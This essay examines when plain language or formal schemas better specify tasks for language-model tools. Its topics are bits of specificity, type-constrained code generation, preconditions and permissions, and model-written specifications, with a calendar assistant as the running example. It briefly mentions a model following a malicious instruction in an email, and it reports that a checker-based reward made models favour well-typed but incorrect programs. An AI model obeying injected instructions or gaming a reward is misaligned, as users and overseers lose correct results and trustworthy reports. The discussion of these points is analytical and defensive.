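To define the terms, suppose a simplified calendar lets a user invite one of 256 contacts, at one of 1,024 start times (about three weeks of half-hour slots), for one of four durations. That makes $256 \times 1024 \times 4 = 2^{20}$ possible meetings, which we assume are equally likely.

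**Entropy, $H$,** is the average number of bits needed to pick out one outcome from all the possible ones. Here it is 20.

**Specificity, $\sigma$,** is the least information about the outcome in the user's mind that a result must contain to be acceptable almost every time. When all outcomes are equally likely, this is approximately

$$\sigma = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of acceptable outcomes}}.$$

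If only one meeting will do, $\sigma$ is 20 bits. If the user wants half an hour with Leo at any of the 16 start times in Thursday's working day, $\sigma$ is $20 - \log_2 16 = 16$ bits. If any meeting will do, $\sigma$ is 0.

**The translation gap, $\Delta$,** is the extra cost of describing the outcome in a language that also has to serve for every other subject. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely messages and long ones to unlikely messages, and what is likely in a calendar may be unlikely in English at large. If $p_M(y)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ in the calendar and $p_{NL}(y)$ its probability in plain language, then

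$$\Delta = \sum_y p_M(y)\,\log_2 \frac{p_M(y)}{p_{NL}(y)}.$$

If plain language gives every meeting an eighth of its calendar probability, because most talk is about other things, $\Delta$ is 3 bits.

**Redundancy, $R$,** is the number of bits by which the average formal description exceeds $H$.

The proof follows the information from one end to the other. The user has an outcome $Y$ in mind, forms a task $T$ that allows some alternatives, writes a description $U$, and receives a result $\hat{Y}$. By a standard result called the data processing inequality, no step in such a chain can add information about $Y$ that the previous step didn't contain. An acceptable result needs $\sigma$ bits about $Y$, so the description must contain at least that many. Adding the translation gap gives the minimum cost of plain language:

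$$L_{\text{plain}} \ge \sigma + \Delta.$$

The formal route describes $Y$ completely, whether or not the task requires it, and costs

$$L_{\text{formal}} = H + R.$$

Plain language can be shorter only if $\sigma + \Delta < H + R$, which puts the threshold at

$$\sigma^* = H + R - \Delta.$$

Take $H = 100$, $R = 10$ and $\Delta = 30$. The formal description costs 110 bits and the threshold is $100 + 10 - 30 = 80$. If the outcomes are equally likely, the costs compare as follows:

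| Specificity $\sigma$ | Acceptable outcomes | Plain language, at least | Formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $2^{80}$ | 50 bits | 110 bits |
| 80 bits | $2^{20}$, about a million | 110 bits | 110 bits |
| 100 bits | 1 | 130 bits | 110 bits |

In this example, from 80 bits upwards, plain language can't be shorter than formal language. Below 80 bits it can be, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because $\sigma + \Delta$ is only the minimum length of the plain-language specification. At 80 bits, a million outcomes would still satisfy the user.

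In the extreme case, where every pixel is arbitrary, a colour image of 250 by 250 pixels takes 1.5 million bits. Wagner and colleagues calculate that describing one exactly would need at least 300,000 characters from a 32-character alphabet, about the length of a novel. People rarely want an image of random noise, but an artist with a particular painting in mind faces a milder version of the same problem.

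Omitting a detail lowers $\sigma$ only when the user is indifferent to it, because more outcomes are then acceptable. A detail that the model is supposed to infer still counts, since a wrong guess makes the result unacceptable. It adds few bits only if it was predictable anyway, as when a business meeting at 2 is understood to be in the afternoon.

### Is the formal description really shorter?

The threshold matters only if $R$ is smaller than $\Delta$. With $R = 40$ in the example, the threshold would be 110 bits, and no task could reach it because the most specific one needs only 100. Plain language could then be shorter even for a complete description. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this condition but expect specialised languages to meet it because people design them for their domain. They also note that real English has redundancy that the theorem leaves out, so descriptions in plain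 language are longer than the minimum.

JSON is not a very economical language. The arguments of the call for Leo's meeting take up 72 characters:

```json
{"attendee": "Leo", "start": "2026-10-08T14:00", "duration_minutes": 30}
```

The sentence "Set up a 30-minute meeting with Leo on 8 October 2026 at 14:00." contains the same details as the JSON in 63 characters. But most of the JSON is field names and punctuation, which anyone who has the schema can predict. The values alone, `Leo 2026-10-08T14:00 30`, take 23 characters. So whether formal notation is shorter depends on whether we count what the sender and receiver have already agreed on.

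How much a plain-language message has to spell out depends on its context. In the calendar example, the 3 bits of $\Delta$ in effect indicate that the message is about a meeting, which is already clear inside a calendar app. Wagner and colleagues argue that the translation gap "persist[s] regardless of model capability", so that even a perfect model couldn't remove it. They are right that no model can know an arbitrary choice that the user hasn't revealed in any way. But the size of the gap also depends on context, and their paper describes users reducing it. People who used the image generator Midjourney gradually adopted terms such as "4k" and "artstation", which worked better with the model than ordinary description.

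The plain-language bound is also too high for very loose tasks. When any outcome will do, the user can say nothing, yet the formula still gives a minimum of 30 bits. If the overhead instead grew in proportion to the amount of detail, plain language would take $1.3\sigma$ bits in the example, and the threshold would rise from 80 to about 85. There would still be a threshold, because a complete description would take 130 bits in plain language and 110 in formal language under either assumption.

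### Short descriptions, checkable descriptions

Length is a poor measure of whether a specification is adequate when a program will act on it, for example by canceling a flight. "A friendly invitation" is short, but no program can reliably check whether an invitation is friendly. The values 30 and 60 take the same number of bits, but one of them gives Leo the wrong meeting.

The theorem allows for a small probability of failure but treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose that typing a sentence saves a user one minute compared with filling in a form, and that the model misreads one sentence in a hundred. If a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, corrections add 0.1 minutes per sentence on average, and typing is clearly better. If a mistake takes five hours to fix, corrections add three minutes on average, and the form is better, even though the sentence is the same length.

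In the theorem, redundancy ($R$) is only a disadvantage, but it also helps catch mistakes. Dijkstra valued it because it turns mistakes into error messages. The field names make the JSON call more than three times as long as the bare values, but they let a validator report which value is missing. Wagner and colleagues note that redundancy can reduce errors, and they list lower error rates and verifiability among the advantages of formal languages. Those are good reasons to use formal languages, but they don't follow from the theorem.

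Karpathy's more recent writing also emphasizes checking. In a November 2025 passage that Willison quotes, he calls verifiability, meaning whether an automated process can score each attempt, the most predictive feature of the new paradigm. He was explaining which tasks models can learn to do well through practice, not arguing for schemas, but his emphasis still differs from the view that asking in English is enough.

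A specification in English can be checked if it has an underlying formal structure. Jin wrote instructions for a kindergarten maths tutor as a finite-state machine in prose, with one state for choosing a difficulty, one for easy questions and one for hard ones. The child could type "MORE" to continue or "CHANGE" to switch. Because the permitted steps were fixed, Jin could score how well the model followed them in each conversation.

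The instructions came in four versions, from loose to extremely explicit. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.00 on the three most explicit versions. ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 on the third version but only 0.39 on the fourth and most explicit, and results for the much smaller Phi-4 were too erratic to show a best version. This is a single toy task, and the drop may be due to a quirk of the wording. Still, an additional sentence in English can make a model follow the others less well, whereas an additional condition in a formal language can only reduce the set of acceptable results.

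### A schema is formal but incomplete

The theorem's biggest simplification is that every formal description is complete. Wagner and colleagues mention in a footnote that a formal expression can stand for a whole set of things, but the formal route in the proof always costs $H + R$, however loose the task. Many formal descriptions leave things open. This one could be a request for any half-hour slot with Leo on Thursday afternoon:

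```json
{"attendee": "Leo", "day": "2026-10-08",
 "earliest": "13:00", "latest": "17:00", "duration_minutes": 30}
```

If a formal language can describe sets of outcomes as briefly as single ones, a loose formal request takes about $\sigma + R$ bits instead of $H + R$. With the numbers above, a task with $\sigma = 20$ would take 30 bits in formal language and at least 50 in plain language. Formal language would be shorter at every level of specificity, so there would be no crossover.

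People find it easier to ask for loose things in words because a formal language can specify a set of acceptable answers only if it has a way to express that set. "Thursday afternoon" is easy to write as two times, but spelling out "a time that won't annoy Leo" might take pages of rules about lunch, deadlines and school runs. Schemas can leave things open too, but plain language also has words for categories that nobody has defined, and a listener can usually apply them.

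A schema such as the one for `create_meeting` also serves a different purpose from the request. It describes which meetings are possible, and in the simplified calendar it would accept all $2^{20}$ of them, so it contains no information about which one this user wants. That information is in the request, which the model combines with the schema.

Wagner and colleagues accept that the effort of learning a formal language raises the threshold, but say it shouldn't eliminate it. I think that depends on how often the language is used, because the effort can eliminate the threshold for a single use. In the example, formal language saves 20 bits on a completely specified task. If learning the notation or designing the schema takes effort equivalent to 2,000 bits, formal language saves more than it took only after 100 such tasks. Calendar developers reach that number on the first day, since they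 write a schema once and an application may use it for a million calls. Someone who wants one unusual chart may never reach it, which is a fair point in favour of Huang's "human" language.

### When the system can ask

The proof covers a single description and a single result, but in a conversation the user can begin with a vague request and add details as needed. Wagner and colleagues reply that this makes plain language less efficient, because people repeat themselves and add emphasis after each failure. They cite a 2023 study in which Midjourney users' prompts became longer and more complex over successive attempts.

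The study shows that people need more words as they get more particular, which nearly any theory would predict. It doesn't show that a formal description would have been shorter, and it used an image generator that returns a picture and waits for the next prompt. A system that asks questions may need far fewer words. If the assistant replies "Leo Brandt or Leo Okafor?", the user can just type "Brandt". By limiting the answer to two options, the question turns the conversation into a small formal interface for one reply. The answer carries only about one bit of information, with hardly any translation gap.

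The central inequality still holds in conversation, since the user's replies have to supply whatever the context doesn't. But conversation lets the user supply only the details that turn out to matter, including the video link they hadn't thought about. This works only if the model recognises that something is missing, and too many questions would make the form attractive again. Wagner and colleagues leave open how a system should decide between asking and assuming.

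### What the argument implies for tools

The theorem is about a person choosing between two languages. Function calling uses both in sequence, and the calendar program needs JSON regardless of which language is shorter. The theorem also gives users no reason to write JSON themselves, because the model has already learned the notation.

The paper also doesn't give developers a number to work with, because it doesn't measure $\Delta$ or $R$ for any real tool and both depend on how much the sender and receiver share beforehand.

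The argument is more useful for deciding what should go into a separate field and what can stay as text. Wagner and colleagues recommend hybrids in which each part of a task uses whichever language suits it, and many tool definitions already work this way. In OpenAI's `send_email` example, `to` has one right value, and a small error could send the email to a stranger, so the developer could require an address from the user's contacts. `body` has thousands of acceptable values, too many to list usefully in a schema, and the developer would gain little from restricting more than its length.

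Users make the same division within a sentence. Someone who writes "please refund order 4471-B, it came far too late" describes the problem in words but copies the order number exactly, because no description of the parcel would be as short or as safe. An application that lets the user pick the order from a list removes the risk of a mistyped digit, although the user can still pick the wrong order.

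## How much of a user's intent can a formal interface check?

A list of orders rules out order numbers that don't exist, but not the wrong choice between two real ones. Software could check more, for instance whether the chosen order really did arrive late, but each further check needs more information. The table shows how far this can go for "Set up a 30-minute meeting with Leo on Thursday at 2":

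| Requirement | What can check it | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The duration is an integer | The grammar, during generation | The schema |
| The duration is 15, 30, 45 or 60 | The grammar, during generation | The schema |
| The meeting ends after it starts | A validator with a line of ordinary code | Both times |
| Leo exists and the slot is free | A database lookup | The address book and the calendar at that moment |
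| The assistant may invite Leo | A permission rule | Who the user is and what the company allows |
| The meeting is as long as the user asked | A person or model that interprets the request | The request and its context |
| The meeting serves the user's purpose | The user, perhaps only afterwards | Why the user wants to meet Leo, and what comes of it |

A developer can sometimes design a tool so that a requirement needs only a simpler check. JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two fields, so a tool that takes `start` and `end` needs ordinary code to check that the meeting ends after it starts. `create_meeting` takes a duration instead of an end time, so it meets this requirement automatically. Similarly, if the schema lists the identifiers of everyone in the address book, the grammar can rule out attendees who aren't in it, but the engine needs a new grammar whenever the address book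 changes.

The sixth requirement is harder to check because the request is in English. A program could search it for a number followed by "minute", but that fails for "half an hour" or "the usual". If the user had picked 30 from a menu, the program could compare that number with the one in the call. A formal check of what the user wants needs a formal record of it, and when the request is spoken or typed, the call itself is often the only such record.

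The simplified calendar from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much of the user's intent formal checks leave open. It had $2^{20}$ possible meetings, all of them schema-valid. If half the slots are free and the assistant may invite a quarter of the contacts, the lookup and the permission rule together leave $2^{17}$, or about 131,000, of which the user wants one. A language model will usually do far better than a random choice among these. But its likely mistakes, such as 60 minutes instead of 30 or the wrong Leo, are near misses that can pass every formal check.

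### Preconditions and permissions

The middle rows of the table correspond to the preconditions in the earlier contract for `create_meeting`, plus a rule about who may do what. In Python, a simplified check that runs before `create_meeting` might look like this:

```python
def check_call(call, user, contacts, calendar, now):
    matches = contacts.find(call.attendee)
    assert len(matches) == 1                       # exactly one Leo
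    assert call.start > now                        # not in the past
    assert calendar.is_free(call.start, call.duration_minutes)
    assert matches[0].company == user.company      # colleagues only
```

If one of the first three conditions fails, the application can return the reason, and the model can ask the user or suggest another time. The last condition is a permission. If Leo works for another company, the application must reject the call even if the user wants it, because the rule expresses the company's intent, not the user's.

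In the customer-service benchmark, most of the well-formed calls that Sankar and colleagues' 45 rules blocked had failed conditions like these. Such a check is reliable only if the facts it uses are correct. A rule can rely on the application's own record that the customer clicked a confirmation button, but not on a `customer_confirmed` field that the model fills in.

The calendar can also change between the check and the booking. Two assistants may both find Thursday at 2 free and both book it, unless the calendar software checks the slot and reserves it in a single operation. A postcondition, such as "the calendar has exactly one new meeting", would catch a double booking, but only after the invitations have gone out. Catching the error late is acceptable for a meeting, which the application can cancel, but less so for a payment.

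What a check can enforce also depends on where it runs. A gateway that reads only the `Mcp-Name` header can block `create_meeting`, but to enforce "colleagues only" it would also have to read the arguments and look up Leo's employer. That rule doesn't depend on the model's interpretation, so a model that misunderstands a request or follows a malicious instruction in an email still can't invite an outsider through this tool. Because the rule is formal, another program may also be able to prove that no combination of arguments can bypass it, which nobody can do for the sentence "only invite colleagues" in a prompt.

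But permission to make a call doesn't mean the user wants it. The rule above lets the assistant book every colleague for every free hour of the week. Narrower permissions limit the damage a misreading can do, but they don't detect the misreading.

### What types can catch

Programming languages offer a larger test of how much a stronger formal check helps, because for decades they have had type systems, which check more than syntax but less than behaviour. A type system records what kind of value each variable holds and rejects a program that, for example, passes a number to a function that takes text. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) enforced these rules during generation for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. In code from the six open models tested, 94% of compilation errors were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors, so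 a grammar check alone would have missed most of them.

A context-free grammar can't enforce types, because whether `num` is a number depends on a declaration that may be many lines back. The team therefore built an automaton that tracks variables and their types as it parses. It also has to look ahead. Suppose the program so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The decoder can't reject `num` yet, because `num.toString()` would be text. It searches the operations available on a number, and on their results, until it finds a sequence that produces text. It then allows `.toString()` but forbids the comma that one of the models, CodeLlama 34B, would otherwise have written.

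Testing the whole vocabulary this way was so slow that every task ran out of time, so the decoder instead draws one token, tests it, and draws another only if that one fails. With the smallest model, the first token passed 99.4% of the time. Generation still took about 40% to 50% longer than without the constraint.

When models wrote programs from descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with tests, the constraint removed 75% and 56% of compilation errors, respectively. Perfect syntax alone would have removed only 9% and 5%. But the share of programs that passed their tests rose by just 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

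The gain is small because most wrong programs compile. By the paper's figures, about 130 of Qwen's 636 unconstrained HumanEval programs failed their tests, but only 17 of those failed to compile, so type checking could not have caught the rest.

In one of the repaired programs, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor, but the function returned nothing if the loop never found one. The type system requires the function to return a number in every case, so the decoder forced the model to continue, and it added `return 1`. The types would also have allowed `return 7`, so the model relied on its own understanding of the task to choose a sensible value.

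The 2025 experiment also had a safety net. The team's checker covered only part of TypeScript, so they kept every program that compiled without the constraint and regenerated only the others. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* removed that safety net in June 2026 by running the same checker on every program. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programs that passed their tests. The 2026 figures are for temperature 1.0, the setting that comes closest to the 2025 baseline:

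| Model | 2025: no constraint | 2025: constraint on failures only | 2026: no constraint | 2026: constraint on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |

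The differences for Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama in the 2026 columns aren't statistically significant, but the others are. The results are consistent with the proof that a mask can't make a correct answer less likely, because that proof applies only when the grammar admits the answer, and this checker often doesn't admit it. It rejected 982 of the 4,231 Gemma 2 2B programs that the real compiler had accepted.

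In one case, a model started to call a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't. After the letters `is`, the checker permitted only names that already existed, so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model got stuck in a loop until it reached the time or length limit. Crashes in the checker caused part of Qwen's loss, but these are a fault of this implementation, not of the method.

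When the same researchers used a complete grammar for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, the constraint improved results by amounts ranging from 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters to 54% for one with 2 billion. Tool schemas are closer to TOML than to TypeScript, so a developer whose engine fully supports the schema is unlikely to have this problem. For richer languages, it is safer to let the model write freely, run the compiler, and constrain only the programs that fail.

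The researchers also trained two models with a reward for any program that passed the checker. Without constrained decoding, the share of HumanEval programs that passed rose from 72% to 92%, but Gemma 2 2B solved 3.7 percentage points fewer of the tasks. The researchers attribute this drop to the reward, which favoured well-typed programs whether or not they were correct.

### When the model writes the specification

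Contracts catch more than types do, but somebody has to write them, and few developers do. Language models could write them too, working from the same plain-language request as the program. Lahiri of Microsoft Research calls this translation of informal requests into checkable specifications intent formalization. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given `[1,2,3,2,4]`, should the program return `[1,2,3,4]`, with one copy of each number, or `[1,3,4]`, without any number that occurred twice? Models typically write the first version. A postcondition for the second could be:

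```python
unique = {n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1}
assert set(result) == unique
```

The first line collects the numbers that occur exactly once in the input, and the second requires the result to contain all of these and no others. A program that keeps one copy of the 2 fails this check, so the misunderstanding produces an error message.

Specifications vary in strength. A single test specifies the right output for one input. A postcondition applies to every input, but software checks it only when the program runs. In a language such as Dafny, a verifier can try to prove the postcondition for all inputs before the program runs. The strongest specifications are so complete that software can generate the program from them. Lahiri cites a system that used language models to turn the prose of internet standards into such specifications, and produced verified code for reading 20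 network formats. A request typed into a chat window leaves out far more than those standards, which are written with unusual care so that programs by different developers can work together.

Specifications written by models can catch real bugs, but in one study they missed most of them. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), models turned code comments into postconditions, which caught 64 historical bugs from industrial-scale Java projects. According to Lahiri, that was one in eight of the bugs in the benchmark, including some that an established tool for inferring such conditions had missed. This is useful, given that it takes a developer almost no effort. The models were much weaker than current ones.

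*A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) concludes from 35 papers that models write single assertions more reliably than complete contracts. That is plausible, since an assertion covers one point in a program, but the success rates behind this conclusion measure different things. One tool produced over half of the helper assertions that Dafny proofs needed. A helper assertion succeeds if the proof goes through, whether or not it expresses what a user wants. Another system produced verifiable specifications for 279 of 384 programs, but a specification that perfectly fits a wrong program is also wrong.

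In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (June 2026), Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues tried to separate specifications that parse from those that mean something sensible. They tested 30 models on TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon use to describe systems in which many things happen at once. Each model had to write a specification from the plain-language comments on an existing one. A parser checked the syntax, and specifications that passed went to a model checker, a program that explores every state a small version of the system can reach and looks for violations of stated properties.

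GPT-5 wrote 26 specifications, all of which parsed, but only 7 passed the model checker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 24 that parsed, of which 3 passed. The 25 open models did worse, with 8.6% of their specifications passing under the best of four prompting methods and none under the other three.

The gap between parsing and passing is a poor measure of how well the models understood the systems. According to the paper, over 97% of the open models' failures under the three methods with no passes came from the test environment, for example because the checker couldn't find another file that the specification referred to. GPT-5 and the Claude models used one of those three methods, but the paper gives no such breakdown for them. Under the best method, 110 of the 122 failures the paper classifies came from invalid settings for the model checker. Success under that method also depended heavily on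 which model wrote the specification. Of the specifications that parsed, 14 of DeepSeek R1 8B's 15 passed the checker, but none of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B's 18 did. It seems more likely that some models habitually wrote invalid settings than that they misunderstood every system.

A model checker only checks a specification against the properties that somebody has listed, so a specification can pass without matching what the user meant. For example, if the only listed property is that no two meetings overlap, a calendar that refuses every booking passes.

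### Who checks the specification?

A specification can show that a program is wrong, but it can't show that the specification itself is right, and a second specification would have the same problem. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) open their critique of program verification with a passage in which the logician J. Barkley Rosser raises this problem with someone who wanted to define logical correctness precisely. The definition was supposed to match Rosser's own vague feeling for correctness, and he asked, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" His answer was that intuition is the final authority. Lahiri similarly says that only the user can judge whether a software specification is correct.

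So the regress ends with a person, but that person doesn't have to read formulas. Concrete cases are easier to judge, and software can produce them. Lahiri describes two measures that use examples with known outputs. A specification is sound on those examples if it accepts every correct output. It is complete to the extent that it rejects outputs that someone has deliberately altered. For the postcondition above and the input `[1,2,3,2,4]`, the correct output is `[1,3,4]`, and four alterations give this:

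| Altered output | Does the postcondition accept it? |
|---|---|
| `[1,2,3,4]` | No, because 2 occurs twice in the input |
| `[1,3]` | No, because 4 is missing |
| `[1,1,3,4]` | Yes |
| `[4,3,1]` | Yes |

The postcondition is sound here, but it rejects only half of the altered outputs. It would accept a program that is meant to remove duplicates but returns the number 1 twice. Lahiri reports a similar oversight in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, but not every shared element to be in the result, so an empty list always satisfied it. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong", but the automated test revealed the omission.

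Software can't determine whether the last row of the table is an error, because `[4,3,1]` is wrong only if the user cares about the order. The measure needs examples that someone has already judged, and it finds only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to introduce.

The TiCoder system checks intent by asking the user about example inputs and outputs. A model writes several candidate programs, and the system looks for inputs that give different outputs. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` should give `[2,2]`. If the user says no, the system discards the candidates that keep duplicates. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

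A calendar assistant could do something similar by generating several calls for the same request and asking a question only if they differ. If half of them invite Leo Brandt and half Leo Okafor, the assistant asks the user to choose. But this method misses errors that all the calls share. If the model always picks Leo Brandt, the assistant won't ask, even if the user meant the other Leo. Developers using TiCoder still misjudged about one program in six.

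The simplest alternative is to show the user the call before it runs: "30 minutes with Leo Okafor, Thursday 8 October, 14:00. Send?" This lets the one person who knows the answer check the sixth row of the table. Ordinary code should write the message from the call's arguments, because a message written by the model might show 30 minutes when the call specifies 60. Confirmation still won't catch errors in details the message leaves out, such as the time zone, or errors the user doesn't notice. Asking about every small action also trains people to press "Send" without reading.

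Judging a specification, like designing a schema, is worth the effort only if many calls rely on it. A company can spend a week reviewing the rule about inviting colleagues, but checking a formal specification of a single meeting may take longer than booking the meeting by hand.

### The calendar and the world

Even if the call fits the schema, the calendar shows the slot as free, the company allows the invitation, and the user has confirmed it, Leo may be unavailable on Thursday at 2. He could have a dentist appointment that he never entered in the calendar, and the check for a free slot covers only what the calendar records.

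Brian Cantwell Smith, a researcher at Xerox and Stanford, made this point about far more dangerous systems in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The paper begins with a false alarm in October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles. The station had picked up its own radar signals reflected off the rising moon. The people who assessed the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

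Smith asked whether a proof that the warning system was correct would have prevented the alarm. Such a proof shows that a program agrees with a formal specification of what it should do. Both are written in terms of the same model, a simplified picture of the world that leaves some things out. The proof can't show that this model is adequate, and the warning system's model left out the moon. Smith therefore thought it was "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call the result correctness, and proposed the name relative consistency.

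A formal check leaves two gaps open. One is between the specification and what its writer meant. Smith gives the example of a program that has to find two numbers whose product is a given number. For 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but isn't what the writer wanted. If the writer excludes 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. Showing the user examples and asking them questions helps with this gap, because the user can see the odd answer and object.

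The other gap is between the picture and the world, and the user may also be unaware of what the picture leaves out. Smith imagines a contract that requires a refrigerator to keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. The contract doesn't forbid the refrigerator from flinging objects across the room when someone opens the door, and a working refrigerator would violate it if the owner put a running toaster inside. Adding clauses helps only with the cases that someone thinks of. Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, claims in a column that egdaylight quotes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The claim is sweeping, but it fits the Thule case, in which the software did what its designers had asked for.

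Smith also asked whose intention counts. The public wants peace, the defence department takes that to mean weapons, the engineers have to recognise certain radar patterns, and a technician writes a program that responds to a difference between two voltages. Each may satisfy the next person up the chain without giving the public what it wanted. Intentions can also differ over a meeting, where the user wants half an hour, the company wants its rule followed, and Leo might prefer an email. The checks in this section cover some of what the user and the company want, but they don't account for Leo's preference unless he declines the invitation.

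In 1985, Smith observed that contracts between people work because readers fill the gaps with common sense, which computer programs then lacked. Current language models have a good deal of it, enough to take "Thursday at 2" to mean the afternoon, but nobody can prove what a model will do in the next unusual case. Smith thought the same was true of people. In his view, all reasoning, human or mechanical, works with partial pictures, so we ask people to be reliable rather than provably correct.

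Smith therefore gave more weight to experience than to proof, which he said is at best added insurance on top of a long trial in real use, with room for failures. A calendar assistant can have such a trial because a wrong meeting can be fixed with an apology and a cancellation, but a missile defence system can't. Smith's practical suggestion for weapons was to slow them down.
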